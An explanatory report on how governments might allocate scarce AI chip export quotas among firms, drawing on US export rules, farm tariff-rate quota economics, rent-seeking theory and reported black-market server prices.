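# How to Allocate Scarce AI Compute Export Quotas Among Competing Firms

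## What an AI compute export quota is

An AI compute export quota is a limit that a government sets on how much AI computing hardware may leave its territory or reach a given country or buyer. The hardware consists of AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325, which are processors built for training or running large AI models. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and running a model means using it to answer users' requests. Developers, the firms that build AI models or services, need chips for both. They can buy chips or rent time on them from cloud operators, which are firms that own data centres. When these firms want more chips than the quota allows, an official has to decide which of them will get fewer than they want.

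US export rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed. In January 2025, one rule set country limits of 790 million TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) equated this with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or about 15,800 TPP per chip. A fixed TPP limit allows fewer chips as they get faster, so total computing power doesn't rise as it would under a limit on the number of chips.

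### Licences and caps

An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item to a named buyer or place. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licences and announces in advance how it will review applications. Applicants can expect approval under a presumption of approval and refusal under a presumption of denial, while under case-by-case review BIS weighs each application. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips of the H200's class from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China. A permission can also cover more than one shipment. Friedland (2024) described a general authorisation BIS had just introduced that let vetted overseas data centres receive chips without their suppliers applying for each shipment.

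A licence requirement alone doesn't limit total exports. BIS could approve every application or none, and approving one firm's application doesn't reduce what is available to others. Under a cap, each approval leaves less for the remaining applicants. Under the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, applications for most countries had a presumption of approval until the country reached its total, after which BIS would refuse them. By contrast, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists new licence requirements under BIS's November 2026 rule for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with no country totals.

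In practice, a licensing office that approves only part of what firms request may be running a quota without announcing its size. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), firms sought permission to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. That gap does not prove rationing, since BIS may have rejected some requests on security grounds or not yet decided them. But the applicants faced much the same problem as they would have under a published cap.

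Governments wrote or considered these quantity limits between January 2025 and November 2026:

- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule allowed most countries 790 million TPP each.
- May 2025: a draft deal allowed the United Arab Emirates 500,000 top Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati firm G42, according to Freifeld, in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*.
- November 2025: the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approvals of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each for G42 and the Saudi firm Humain.
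- January 2026: BIS limited exports of each eligible chip to China to half the TPP that US customers had received.
- March 2026: US officials discussed a cap of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese buyer, in Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026).
- March 2026: a US draft tied exports of 200,000 chips or more to foreign investment or security assurances, in TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026).
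- July 2026: China weighed its own limit of 200,000 H200s, under half of what its firms had requested, according to Zafar (2026), in *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban*.
- November 2026: BIS required a licence for chips bound for data centres that provide Chinese firms with more than 12 million TPP, and withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The entries differ widely in legal force. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the two March 2026 entries were proposals. The January 2026 limit is a ratio, so the number of chips it allows depends on US sales. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips* estimates the limit at about 900,000 H200-equivalents.

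### Tariff-rate quotas and quota rent

None of these limits has a record as long as that of limits on farm trade. Governments have rationed imports by quantity since the years after the First World War, and the world trade agreement on agriculture of the 1990s allowed them to convert their import quotas into tariff-rate quotas. A tariff-rate quota (TRQ) applies a low tariff to imports up to a set amount and a higher tariff beyond it. *The Economics of TRQ Administration*, by the US Department of Agriculture economist Skully (1999), explains how TRQs work with a diagram that translates easily into numbers.

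Prices here are multiples of a good's world price, which is set at 1. The low tariff, t, is 0.10 and applies to the first 100 units. The high tariff, T, is 0.60 and applies to every unit after that. The first 100 units therefore cost an importer 1.10 each, and any further unit costs 1.60. The outcome depends on how much the country wants to import. Skully distinguished four levels of demand, and the figures below are invented to fit them.

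| Demand for imports | Units imported | Domestic price | Rent per unit within the quota | Total rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too weak to support imports | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 60 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong | 100 | 1.40 | 0.30 | 30 |
| Very strong | 130 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 50 |

With moderate demand the quota has no effect, and the low tariff works like any other tariff. With strong demand, importers want to bring in more than 100 units at 1.10, say 150, but the 101st unit would cost 1.60 to land and no buyer will pay that much for it. Imports stop at 100 and the domestic price rises to 1.40, the level at which buyers want exactly 100 units. Anyone with permission to import within the quota can now buy at 1.10 and sell at 1.40.

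That profit is the quota rent, the profit a quota right gives its holder because the quota keeps the good scarce. A quota right is permission to ship or receive a stated amount within the fixed total. Skully's formula is

R = P − (1 + t)

where P is the domestic price and t the in-quota tariff. Here R = 1.40 − (1 + 0.10) = 0.30 per unit, or 30 on the whole quota. With very strong demand, buyers will pay 1.60, so imports at the high tariff become worthwhile and the price stops rising. The rent has then reached its maximum, T − t, which is 0.50. The extra 30 units earn no rent, because their importers paid the full high tariff.

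In principle, a government could remove the rent by raising the in-quota tariff to P − 1, here from 0.10 to 0.40. Skully argued that this fails in practice because the government would need precise knowledge of demand, it would have to keep changing the rate as the market moved, and world trade rules forbid a tariff that varies in this way. The rent therefore remains, and the allocation method determines who collects it.

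### Four ways to allocate a quota

Under *first come, first served*, quota goes to applicants or shipments in order of arrival until it runs out. *Historical allocation* divides it according to each firm's past exports, imports, sales or production. With *licensing on demand*, firms apply for amounts in advance, and if the requests exceed the quota, the authority reduces the requests or chooses among them. In the version Skully described, it cuts every request by the same proportion. An *auction* gives the quota to the highest bidders. In the example above, they would offer close to 0.30 a unit, the value of the right, so most of the rent would go to the government.

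Governments have long disagreed over which of these is fair. According to Skully, League of Nations conferences had produced four positions by 1930 on how a quota could treat all trading partners alike: that it could not, that every country should get an equal share, that shares should follow current trade, and that imports should be admitted first come, first served. Later trade law never settled on one. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) reported 1,278 tariff-rate quotas for 1996 and enforced 632 of them. Of the enforced quotas, they allocated 314 by licensing on demand, 104 by first come, first served, 76 by auction and 30 by past shares. The rest went through state trading bodies, producer groups, or mixed and unspecified methods. These counts show which methods governments found convenient, but are poor evidence of which ones work.

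### Three ways an allocation can fail

Rent-seeking is spending effort or money to win a quota right without producing anything more. A firm that would gain 30 from a quota can rationally spend up to 30 on lobbyists, lawyers or speculative applications. If several firms do this, their combined spending can exceed the quota's value.

Underfill is quota left unused even though firms wanted more than they were given. The fill rate, the share of a quota used in its period, is not enough to identify it. When a quota does not fill, Skully's test compares the domestic price with the cost of landing a unit at the low tariff, 1 + t. If the price is at or below that cost, there was no unmet demand. If the price is higher, firms passed up profitable trades, and the allocation method is one possible cause. Fill rates are even less reliable for comparing allocation methods. In the WTO's data, historical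 allocation had higher fill rates than auctions, but governments had chosen the method for each product, often considering how sensitive its imports were, so the rates reflect the product as well as the method.

Entrenchment means that established firms keep their quota whether or not they remain its best users. The cost of leaving quota with the wrong firm can be calculated. The USDA Economic Research Service's *TRQ Administrative Methods*, a chapter by Skully, supposes two kinds of supplier, one with low costs and one with costs so high that it enters only because the quota raises the price. If their costs are 1.10 and 1.40 and each kind gets half of the 100 units, the low-cost firms earn 15 in rent. The other 15 is lost to the higher costs of firms that would not be in the market without the quota.

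In *Economics of Tariff-Rate Quota Administration*, Skully (2001) concluded that auctions are the best method and that historical allocation is the most likely to discriminate. Skully judged methods by quota fill and by whether trade went to the most efficient suppliers, so the ranking does not directly measure rent-seeking. The ranking also assumes that holders may not trade their quota rights. If trading is allowed, it can partly correct a poor first allocation.

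### Where farm quotas and chip quotas differ

AI compute export quotas and farm trade quotas both ration a fixed amount that is smaller than demand. In both cases, the right to a share is worth money, and the same four allocation methods are available. Evidence from farm trade about how firms behave in a queue or an auction should therefore carry over reasonably well, although several other features of farm trade do not.

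The largest difference is that a TRQ lets anyone import more by paying the higher tariff, which in the example held the price at 1.60 and the rent at 0.50. A chip cap has no such option, so the price in the capped market and the rent can both keep rising with demand. All else equal, this gives firms more reason to fight over the quota. A firm left out has no legal fallback except renting computing power elsewhere, where the rules allow it.

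Skully's diagram also assumes a competitive world market in which importers can buy any amount of an identical product at the world price. AI chips have few makers, and the licence applications that the House committee disclosed concerned only two, Nvidia and AMD. A seller with little competition can raise its price in the capped market and take part of the rent that would otherwise go to quota holders. Supply can also be tight, and the January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers. The chips also differ from one another, and Skully, writing for the USDA Economic Research Service, noted that variety among the goods under one quota raises the risk of both underfill and biased trade.

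Chips also lose value within a few years, as newer ones overtake them. In December 2025, *US Poised to Loosen Nvidia Chip Export Limits to China* (Curry, 2025) placed the H200 about 18 months behind Nvidia's most advanced chip. A chip delayed by a year of paperwork therefore reaches its buyer a good part of a generation late, whereas a tonne of sugar is as useful next year as it is now. New generations also distort limits that count chips. The Emirati allowance of 500,000 chips a year covers Nvidia's Blackwell chips at first and its Rubin and Feynman generations later, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE*, so the same number permits more computing power with each generation.

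Unlike a sugar quota, which can go to any importer who pays the tariff, a chip quota also requires screening. Before BIS will consider an application to export H200s to China, the exporter must describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on customers, list certain remote users, confirm that the chips have no military end use, and arrange for an independent US laboratory to test the shipment. Only a buyer who can pass this screening can use a quota right in chips, which leaves fewer eligible bidders in an auction and makes rights hard to resell.

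The two kinds of quota also have different purposes. Importing governments use farm quotas to shelter their own producers, and under trade law they should keep each supplier's share close to what it would have been without the restriction. A government caps chip exports to change who ends up with computing power. BIS said one aim of its January 2026 conditions was to keep the destination's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. An official with that aim may not mind if part of the quota goes unused. It makes sense to count unused quota as a failure only once the government has decided that the permitted amount is safe to ship.

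## Deciding what to ration, who may hold it and what it is worth

Before using any of the four allocation methods, the government must decide what one unit of quota is, who may hold it, and which applicants are safe to supply. It also needs a rough estimate of what a quota right will be worth, because firms will spend more to win a more valuable right.

### Counting chips or counting computing power

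A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The multiplication corrects for chips running faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's B300 performs 14,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*, which gives it a TPP of about 56,000. An H200-class chip has a TPP of about 15,800. The exports a cap allows therefore depend on how the government wrote it.

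| Cap | Filled with H200-class chips | Filled with B300s |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 chips | 790 million TPP | 2.8 billion TPP |
| 790 million TPP | 50,000 chips | about 14,100 chips |

A firm with a right to a number of chips will use it on the fastest model it can get, so under the first cap, switching to B300s multiplies the destination's computing power by three and a half. The AI Diffusion Rule set a TPP limit for small orders too, allowing most buyers outside the restricted countries to receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. Perkins Coie put that at about 1,700 high-end chips, but it would cover only 480 B300s.

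TPP has weaknesses of its own. It leaves out memory, and a chip running a large model often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. A firm with a tight TPP quota would therefore look for chips with a lot of memory relative to their rating. BIS seems to have noticed this gap, because the same rule made exporters report memory bandwidth when they notified it of certain shipments to restricted countries. The B300's rating also rests on 4-bit arithmetic, which suits running models better than training them, so a firm that trains at higher precision gains less from a B300 than the ratings suggest. TPP is also harder to check than a chip count, because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre but has to look up or measure their speed. For a government that cares about computing power, these weaknesses are reasons to write the model and number of chips into each licence and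 perhaps add a memory limit, but they are weak reasons to return to a cap on the number of chips alone.

Regulators also need to decide whether a quota limits the chips a firm adds each year or the total it has installed. A limit of 50,000 chips a year lets a firm accumulate 250,000 over five years, minus any that wear out. A limit on the installed total requires a firm that reaches it to retire old chips before adding new ones. The AI Diffusion Rule set a yearly limit for small orders and a limit on the installed total for some data-centre operators.

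### Choosing the holder

Whoever holds the quota right has a large say in who ends up using the chips.

| Holder | Who chooses the final user | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The maker, when it decides which orders to fill | Large repeat customers are likely to come first |
| Cloud operator | The operator, through its rental contracts | An operator that also builds models can keep the capacity for itself |
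| Developer | The developer, which is usually the user | It still needs a willing seller and a data centre |
| Destination government | A ministry or a firm it favours | Firms lobby a second time, in another capital |

Giving the right to the *chip maker* is the simplest option to run, because there are few makers and they already choose among their customers. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that demand far exceeded supply (Stan, 2026, *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*). A company in that position has to turn buyers away or make them wait, with or without a quota. Citing a statement by Taiwanese prosecutors, *倒卖B300* (财经杂志, 2026), a report by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, said that a buyer of B300 servers must pass Nvidia's review to join a "white list" and declare what the machines are for, and that an order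 of eight or more brings a site inspection. Nvidia also reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*), a figure no government had set.

This private rationing continues whichever holder the government picks. A developer with a right to 1,000 chips gets none until Nvidia agrees to sell them, and Nvidia can take part of the rent through its price. Boughner, de Gorter and Sheldon noted in *The Economics of Two-Tier Tariff-Rate Import Quotas in Agriculture* (2000) that the owner of a right does not always end up with the rent in farm trade either. This becomes a serious problem for auctions when one supplier is dominant.

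The AI Diffusion Rule, as BIS wrote it, gave *cloud operators* the strongest position. Vetted operators from the United States and 18 allied countries and territories could receive chips without any TPP limit and install them in most of the world. They could place up to 25% of their total computing power in the middle group of countries, which had quotas, and up to 7% in any one of them. American operators also had to keep at least half at home. An operator that owned the equivalent of 1 million H200-class chips could have put 70,000 in a country whose own quota was 50,000. Because the allowance was a percentage of what the operator already owned, the largest firms got the largest allowances. Vetted operators from other countries got a fixed amount for each country instead.

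The small-order exception came closest to giving the right to the *developer*, because it belonged to the final recipient and exporters could not ship through distributors. But many developers rent computing power and own no data centre, so permission to receive chips is useless to them. To let developers choose, a government would need to give them a right they could take to any approved operator, who would then import the chips for them.

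*Destination governments* had a smaller part under that rule. A government could double its country's quota to about 100,000 high-end chips by giving the United States certain assurances, but firms still applied to BIS individually. Governments had a larger part in farm trade, where some importing governments gave exporting countries fixed shares and the exporting governments licensed their own firms. Boughner and her co-authors noted that the European Union required such export licences for 21 of its 85 TRQs in 1996. They added that world trade rules do not require the shares to go to the lowest-cost exporters and that the shares usually could not be traded, so a poor division tended to last.

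For most chip quotas, the cloud operator is probably the most practical holder because it has the building, the power supply and the customer records that an inspector would want to see. But developers then depend on the operator's choice of tenants, and a government that cares who the tenants are has to write conditions on them into the licence.

### Screening before dividing

Allocating a chip quota means deciding whether each buyer is safe to supply and how much of the limited amount it should get. The other applicants don't affect the safety decision, but they largely determine the quantity. It therefore makes sense to finish the safety screening and publish the list of eligible firms before dividing the quota among them. The authority then knows how much the eligible firms want in total, and so whether it needs to ration at all.

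The AI Diffusion Rule followed part of this order. Before a vetted operator could receive chips, it had to commit to specified security measures and disclose its dealings with governments and militaries in the restricted countries, and several agencies reviewed its application. BIS planned to list the approved operators in its regulations, along with the approved sites of American and allied operators.

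If the same official decides whether a firm is secure enough and how much quota it gets, neither a rejected firm nor the legislators reviewing the decision can tell whether the firm failed on security or the quota ran short. The firm then doesn't know whether to improve its security or apply again next year. The official can also use a doubtful security finding to avoid an awkward choice between two firms, or overlook a real weakness when there is quota left and pressure to use it.

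Discretion of this kind also leads firms to spend money on influencing officials. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society*, Krueger's 1974 study of import licensing, describes how firms respond when officials decide case by case. They travel to the capital or move their offices there, and some pay bribes, hire officials' relatives, or give officials jobs when they retire. Published screening criteria reduce what firms can gain this way but don't eliminate it.

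A fair objection to screening applicants separately from dividing the quota is that risk depends on quantity. A government might trust a university with 200 chips but not with 20,000. Screening can account for this by giving each applicant a ceiling instead of a yes or no, and the government can then divide the quota within those ceilings. Screening should also identify each applicant's ultimate owner, so that one company cannot appear on the list as several.

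Passing a screen once is weak evidence of how a buyer will behave later. In August 2026 prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged nine people over exports of B300 servers. According to 财经杂志, the prosecutors allege that a company posed as the end user to buy the servers in three batches, with help from insiders at the Taiwanese arms of Nvidia and the server maker Supermicro. The servers then allegedly went to mainland China, some of them through a company set up in Japan. If the allegations are true, insiders undermined the seller's own screening, and an authority that relies on chip makers to check buyers takes on that risk.

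### Whether the quota binds

A chip cap, like a farm quota, creates rent only when it is the tightest limit on purchases. The chip maker's output or restrictions from the buyer's own government may be tighter. The Standard reported that no H200s had reached China by spring 2026, even though both governments had approved the exports, because they still disagreed about the conditions. More US licences would not have increased shipments at that point.

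The total that firms request is weak evidence that a quota binds, because firms that expect to get a quarter of what they ask for have an incentive to ask for four times what they need. Prices are harder to inflate, and chips have an active, though illegal, market where prices can be observed.

### What the black market shows

A B300 server holds eight chips and leaves the factory in the United States at about $550,000, according to 财经杂志. Its price in China rose through 2026. TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* described a doubling from about 4 million yuan to 8 million. In Shenzhen, sellers were quoting more than 15 million in September and more than 17 million, or about $2.5 million, by 10 October. The reports since then are in dollars:

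- $2.8 million on 9 November, in Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.
- Up to $3.4 million on 26 November, five to six times the US price, in Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*.
- $3 million on 3 December, in 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, citing the South China Morning Post.

At $3 million, a server costs $2.45 million more than in the US, or about $306,000 more per chip. Across a quota of 50,000 chips, that would be a rent of about $15 billion. This figure is not a sound basis for planning, for several reasons.

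The price of a smuggled server has to cover the cost of breaking the law. Each middleman takes a cut, and officials in a third country may seize the goods. If one server in four is lost on the way, the smuggler must charge a third more for each of the others to recover the cost. Sellers also default. A contract from 8 September that 财经杂志 examined set a price of 10.3 million yuan for delivery within four to eight weeks, while servers available immediately cost over 15 million. Some of that difference paid for prompt, certain delivery. Even a 30% penalty did not reliably hold sellers to their contracts. One trader gave the example of a server promised for 7 million yuan that was worth 13 million when it arrived. The seller could pay the 2.1 million penalty, sell to someone else and still come out 3.9 million ahead.

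The black-market price is also what the keenest buyers pay for a few machines. A legal quota would bring in many more, and each extra chip would go to a buyer willing to pay less, so the rent per chip would fall as the quota grew. Many of the quotes are only asking prices, some for servers that do not exist. Shenzhen resellers told the South China Morning Post that B300s had sold out. The B300 is also banned, and a right to import the older H200, which the United States licenses for China, must be worth less.

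However, a large company with lawyers and foreign shareholders may refuse to buy smuggled servers at any price and still pay a great deal for a lawful one with a warranty. The black-market price doesn't reflect that demand, so it isn't a strict ceiling, although this effect is unlikely to outweigh the other considerations.

Rental prices reflect less of the smuggler's risk than server prices do. The price of an hour on a B300 in the United States fell from $7.72 in October to $7.19 in late November, 方 reported, while rental prices in China rose by nearly 10% from mid-November, when BIS restricted Chinese firms' use of chips in foreign data centres. Sellers then began offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres that served Chinese customers, according to two people cited in Stan's report. Computing power became cheaper outside the restricted market and more expensive inside it, as it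 would if the quota rent were rising. These changes are far smaller than the fivefold gap in server prices, but without the level of Chinese rental prices they indicate only the direction in which the quota rent moved.

An official could reasonably start by valuing the rights at a small fraction of the black-market gap, then correct that estimate as legal sales come in. Even at a tenth of the gap, about $30,000 a chip, the rights to 3,300 chips would be worth $100 million.

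### How rent turns into waste

If a firm simply received that $100 million, the rent would be a transfer from one part of society to another. Krueger argued that firms use up real resources competing for the rent. Her model has farmers who grow food and distributors who export some of it in exchange for imports. When the government caps imports, their price rises and distributors earn more than farmers. People then leave farming to seek import licences until the average income in distribution, including those who get no licence, is no better than a farmer's. The country grows less food and gets no more imports in return. A tariff that cut imports by the same amount would avoid this extra loss, because the government would collect the price difference and there would be no licences to compete for.

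How firms waste resources depends on the rule for allocating licences. Krueger noted that when officials allocated them by factory capacity, a firm could profit from building more capacity even while its existing plant stood idle. When officials cut all applications by the same proportion, too many small importers entered the trade, each handling less than the efficient amount. In her account, bribes can also cause waste. If they make a government post lucrative, people spend years getting the qualifications for it or stay unemployed while they wait for one.

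Krueger estimated the rents from several kinds of government control in India in 1964 at 7.3% of national income. Import licences alone accounted for 5.1%, as Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger* notes. In her sample of Turkish imports from 1968, goods that cost 1,443 million lira to land, duties included, sold wholesale for 3,568 million. After allowing wholesalers a 50% markup, she valued the licences at 1,404 million. Scaled up to all imports, that was about 15% of Turkey's national product. These figures are the value of the licences and so an upper bound on the cost of rent-seeking, as Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) points out, though people often quote them as the cost itself.

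The trade in smuggled B300s partly illustrates the process. In August a trader went to a Shenzhen hotel where the owner of some servers was said to be staying. He found 40 or 50 people waiting outside, and everyone he asked was another middleman. 财经杂志 reported that former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners had gone into the business, and that most made nothing. After two months the trader had not closed a sale.

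How much of the rent gets used up? The economist Gordon Tullock gave the standard model, in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of everything the contestants spend. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, illustrates the rule with two political parties buying advertisements. For a quota right worth V, a firm that spends x when all firms together spend X can expect to gain

V × x/X − x

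It spends up to the point where one more dollar adds exactly a dollar to the expected prize. With n identical firms, that happens when each spends V(n − 1)/n², so together they spend

V × (n − 1)/n

Five firms competing for a quota worth $100 million spend $16 million each, or $80 million in total. Each firm's one-in-five chance of winning is worth $20 million, so it expects to gain $4 million. No firm can do better by changing only its own spending. Raising it to $17 million, for example, would lift a firm's chance from 20% to just under 21%, which is worth slightly less than the extra $1 million. Total spending is $50 million with two firms and $90 million with ten. These figures are the same if the official divides the quota in proportion to spending instead of picking a single winner.

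The result assumes that a fixed number of firms value the right equally, lobby equally well and don't mind risk, and that everything they spend is waste. Real contests differ from these assumptions in ways that can make the waste larger or smaller.

Firms spend less competing for the right when they value it unequally. If one of two firms values it at $100 million and the other at $40 million, the weaker firm holds back, so the stronger one can spend less too, and together they spend about $29 million. The effect fades when there are many firms of each kind.

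Free entry makes the waste worse. Suppose that preparing an application costs $4 million before any lobbying. Five firms will still enter, because each expects to gain $4 million after paying for lobbying, which just covers the preparation. Their preparation costs add $20 million to the $80 million spent on lobbying, so together the firms spend as much as the prize is worth.

Some of the money may also buy something useful. If a firm builds a more secure data centre to impress the licensing office, the added security remains whether or not the firm wins a quota.

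Of these assumptions, an authority has the most control over how strongly spending affects success. If the official's choice responds only half as strongly to spending (in the formula, each firm's chance depends on the square root of what it spends), the five firms spend $40 million instead of $80 million. If the choice doesn't respond at all, as in a lottery among a fixed list of screened firms, they have no reason to lobby over the result. Cutting the number of contestants also reduces the waste, but it shuts firms out, and those left are usually incumbents.

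## First come, first served

An authority that allocates by order of arrival keeps a running total of what it has accepted and never has to compare firms. Either the importing country's customs service or the exporting country's government can keep the total, and the choice affects who bears the risk of arriving too late.

### At customs or by certificate

When customs keeps the running total, an importer buys the goods, ships them and files an entry when they land. Customs then subtracts the amount from the remaining quota. Once the quota is used up, importers pay the higher tariff on later shipments under a TRQ. Under an absolute quota, later shipments can't enter at all. From 2018 the United States ran absolute quotas of this kind on steel from several countries. In its 2022 instructions, U.S. Customs and Border Protection counted a shipment on a given day only if the importer had filed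 the entry and scheduled payment, and the goods had reached port by 4:30 p.m. An importer who missed the quota could store the steel in a warehouse or foreign trade zone, re-export it or destroy it.

When the exporting country tracks how much of the quota has been used, an exporter asks its own government for a certificate for each shipment. If enough of the quota is left, the government subtracts the shipment and issues the certificate, which the buyer presents at customs to claim the low tariff. So the exporter knows before the goods leave whether the quota has room for them.

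An importer in a customs queue often doesn't know how much of the quota has been used. Skully pointed out that some countries take days, weeks or even months to tell their customs offices that a quota is full, and then bill importers for the extra tariff. In the example used earlier, a unit costs 1.10 to import within the quota and 1.60 beyond it, and sells for 1.40. If importers have used 95 of the 100 units when a shipment of 20 arrives, its first 5 units earn 0.30 each and the other 15 lose 0.20 each, for an overall loss of 1.5. At these prices, an importer who can't see the running total should ship only if the chance of getting in under the quota is above 40%. Cautious firms will stay away as the quota nears its end, and part of it can go unused even though the trade is profitable. Skully added that a government may have reasons to keep importers uncertain, since late notice brings in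 extra tariff revenue and a false report that the quota is full protects domestic producers.

Certificates remove the risk of stranded shipments, but because asking for one costs little, a firm can claim quota for goods it may never ship. In the customs queue, a firm has to spend money on goods before it can claim anything. An export licence for chips works like a certificate, so a chip queue is more exposed to unused claims than to stranded shipments.

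### When the queue becomes a race

If demand is below the quota, a firm's place in the queue doesn't matter, because every firm gets the full amount it requests. Newcomers get the same terms as old firms, and the authority only has to keep a ledger. Officials have no choices to make, so there is nothing to lobby them about, and it is hard to think of a method that is cheaper to run or fairer.

When firms expect the quota to run out, arriving early is worth the whole quota rent. In the example, a unit that arrives in time earns 0.30 and a unit that arrives just too late earns nothing, so an importer can rationally spend up to 0.30 per unit on spare lorries, storage near the border or shipping months earlier than needed. Like lobbying, this spending is rent-seeking, but it goes towards arriving sooner.

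The clearest case is Switzerland, which until the end of 1995 divided its import quota for white wine according to past shares. On 1 January 1996 it switched to a first come, first served tariff-rate quota (TRQ), with a low tariff on imports within the quota and a much higher one on the rest. Joerin and Lengwiler (2004) report in *Learning from Financial Markets* that a few big firms organised enough transport to use up the entire quota by the end of the first week of January. Everyone else paid the high tariff for the rest of the year.

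The race also led cheap wine to displace better wine, and overseas suppliers lost out. Joerin and Lengwiler don't give the reasons, but a firm trying to fill every lorry in the first days of January will probably load whatever is available in bulk a day's drive away. Trade officials had worried about distance long before. Skully cites a history of the League of Nations conferences that found fairly unanimous agreement that races to the border unduly favoured nearby countries and those with better transport.

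After first come, first served failed within a week in 1996, the government switched to auctions. In 2001 it merged the white wine quota into a larger one for all wines. Importers did not fill the larger quota, so first come, first served was acceptable again, and the government planned to return to it.

Before the Second World War, Canadian farmers raced to fill an American cattle quota. The United States charged 1.5 cents a pound on Canadian cattle within the quarterly quota and 3 cents beyond it, a difference of $15 on a 1,000-pound animal. Farmers therefore rushed their cattle across the border at the start of each quarter, particularly to the market at St Paul, Minnesota. So many arrived in the same few days that prices there fell. Farmers on both sides of the border lost money, and the Canadians who had sold within the quota lost part of their rent.

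The American steel quotas are weaker evidence of a race, though they are sometimes read as one. They took effect on 1 June 2018 for Argentina, Brazil and South Korea, each with 54 product categories. Crowell & Moring's *No Section 232 Product Exclusions* (2018) reported that month that 40 of Argentina's categories were already full, along with 18 of Brazil's and 9 of South Korea's. Baker McKenzie (2018) noted that customs bulletins from the first days of June already listed full categories. Importers are unlikely to have filled them in under a week. The quotas probably covered all of 2018, so that steel landed before June had already used them up. The customs notice on Korean steel suggests this by referring to a "2018 quota period". Importers with steel still at sea lost out without having had a chance to hurry.

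### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a queue for AI chips in most countries. Each country would have had a cap of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 high-end chips, which BIS meant to last from 2025 to 2027. BIS would have approved applications by default until the country reached its cap. The cap applied to installed chips, so a chip that failed or left the country would have made room for another.

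The BIS rule has no queue by filing date, no tie-break, and no provision for an order larger than the amount left. Priority follows only from BIS's plan to add up the TPP it had licensed, which means a firm would secure its share on the day BIS approved its application, whenever it had applied. Suppose one firm applies in March and BIS spends two months asking about its customers, while a second firm applies in April and gets its licence in three weeks. The second firm takes the last of the quota. This system is first approved, first served, and it gives officials back some of the discretion that a queue is supposed to remove, because they could decide who won by how quickly they handled each application.

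BIS also described the count in two ways. In its explanation of the rule, BIS said it would total the chips licensed "in a given calendar year", but under the regulation itself, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, it would count them cumulatively from 2025. The regulation would normally prevail, but a firm deciding in November whether to rush an order would have wanted to be sure that the quota would not reset in January.

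The rule did more to prevent idle claims. Each application needed a purchase order or an equally firm contract for the actual number of chips, and BIS would generally license no more than that number. Licences would last one year instead of the usual four. These conditions would have discouraged pure speculation, but a firm risked little by signing an order, because the order could be conditional on getting the licence. A firm with an unfinished data centre could also tie up quota for a year, because BIS counted chips when it licensed them.

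In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS set up a public dashboard to show how much of its quota each country had used. That would have dealt with Skully's problem of late notice, but it would also have shown every firm when to rush for the remaining quota.

Much of the trade would have bypassed the queue altogether.

| Route | Limit | Counted towards the country's total? |
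|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | Whatever remained of the 790 million TPP | Yes |
| Small-order exception | 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year | No |
| Vetted national operator | 633 million TPP per firm in each country in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | No |
| Chips sent abroad for manufacturing work or storage | No TPP limit | No |

MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control* also lists the small-order exception as outside the national totals. The exception was larger than it looks. A buyer using it fully for three years would receive 80.7 million TPP, or about 5,100 H200-class chips, and ten such buyers would bring in more computing power than the country's entire quota. The ten would need different ultimate parent companies, because BIS counted orders by parent, but even a middle-sized economy has ten such companies that might want a few thousand chips each.

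The allowance for vetted national operators was larger still. By 2027 one operator could have held the equivalent of about 320,000 H200-class chips in a single country, more than six times the country's total. Vetted American and allied cloud operators had a separate route. BIS said it wanted the country totals to encourage firms to seek vetted status, and a firm that obtained it would leave the queue. The firms still in the queue would mostly be those that wanted more than the small-order limit and either could not meet the security standards or were based in a country without the required agreement with the United States.

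How hard firms would have had to compete for the quota depended on the country. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* criticised BIS for giving every country the same total, "be it India or the Solomon Islands". A queue would have worked well in the Solomon Islands, where there is no demand for 50,000 advanced chips, but India's quota could have run out very quickly.

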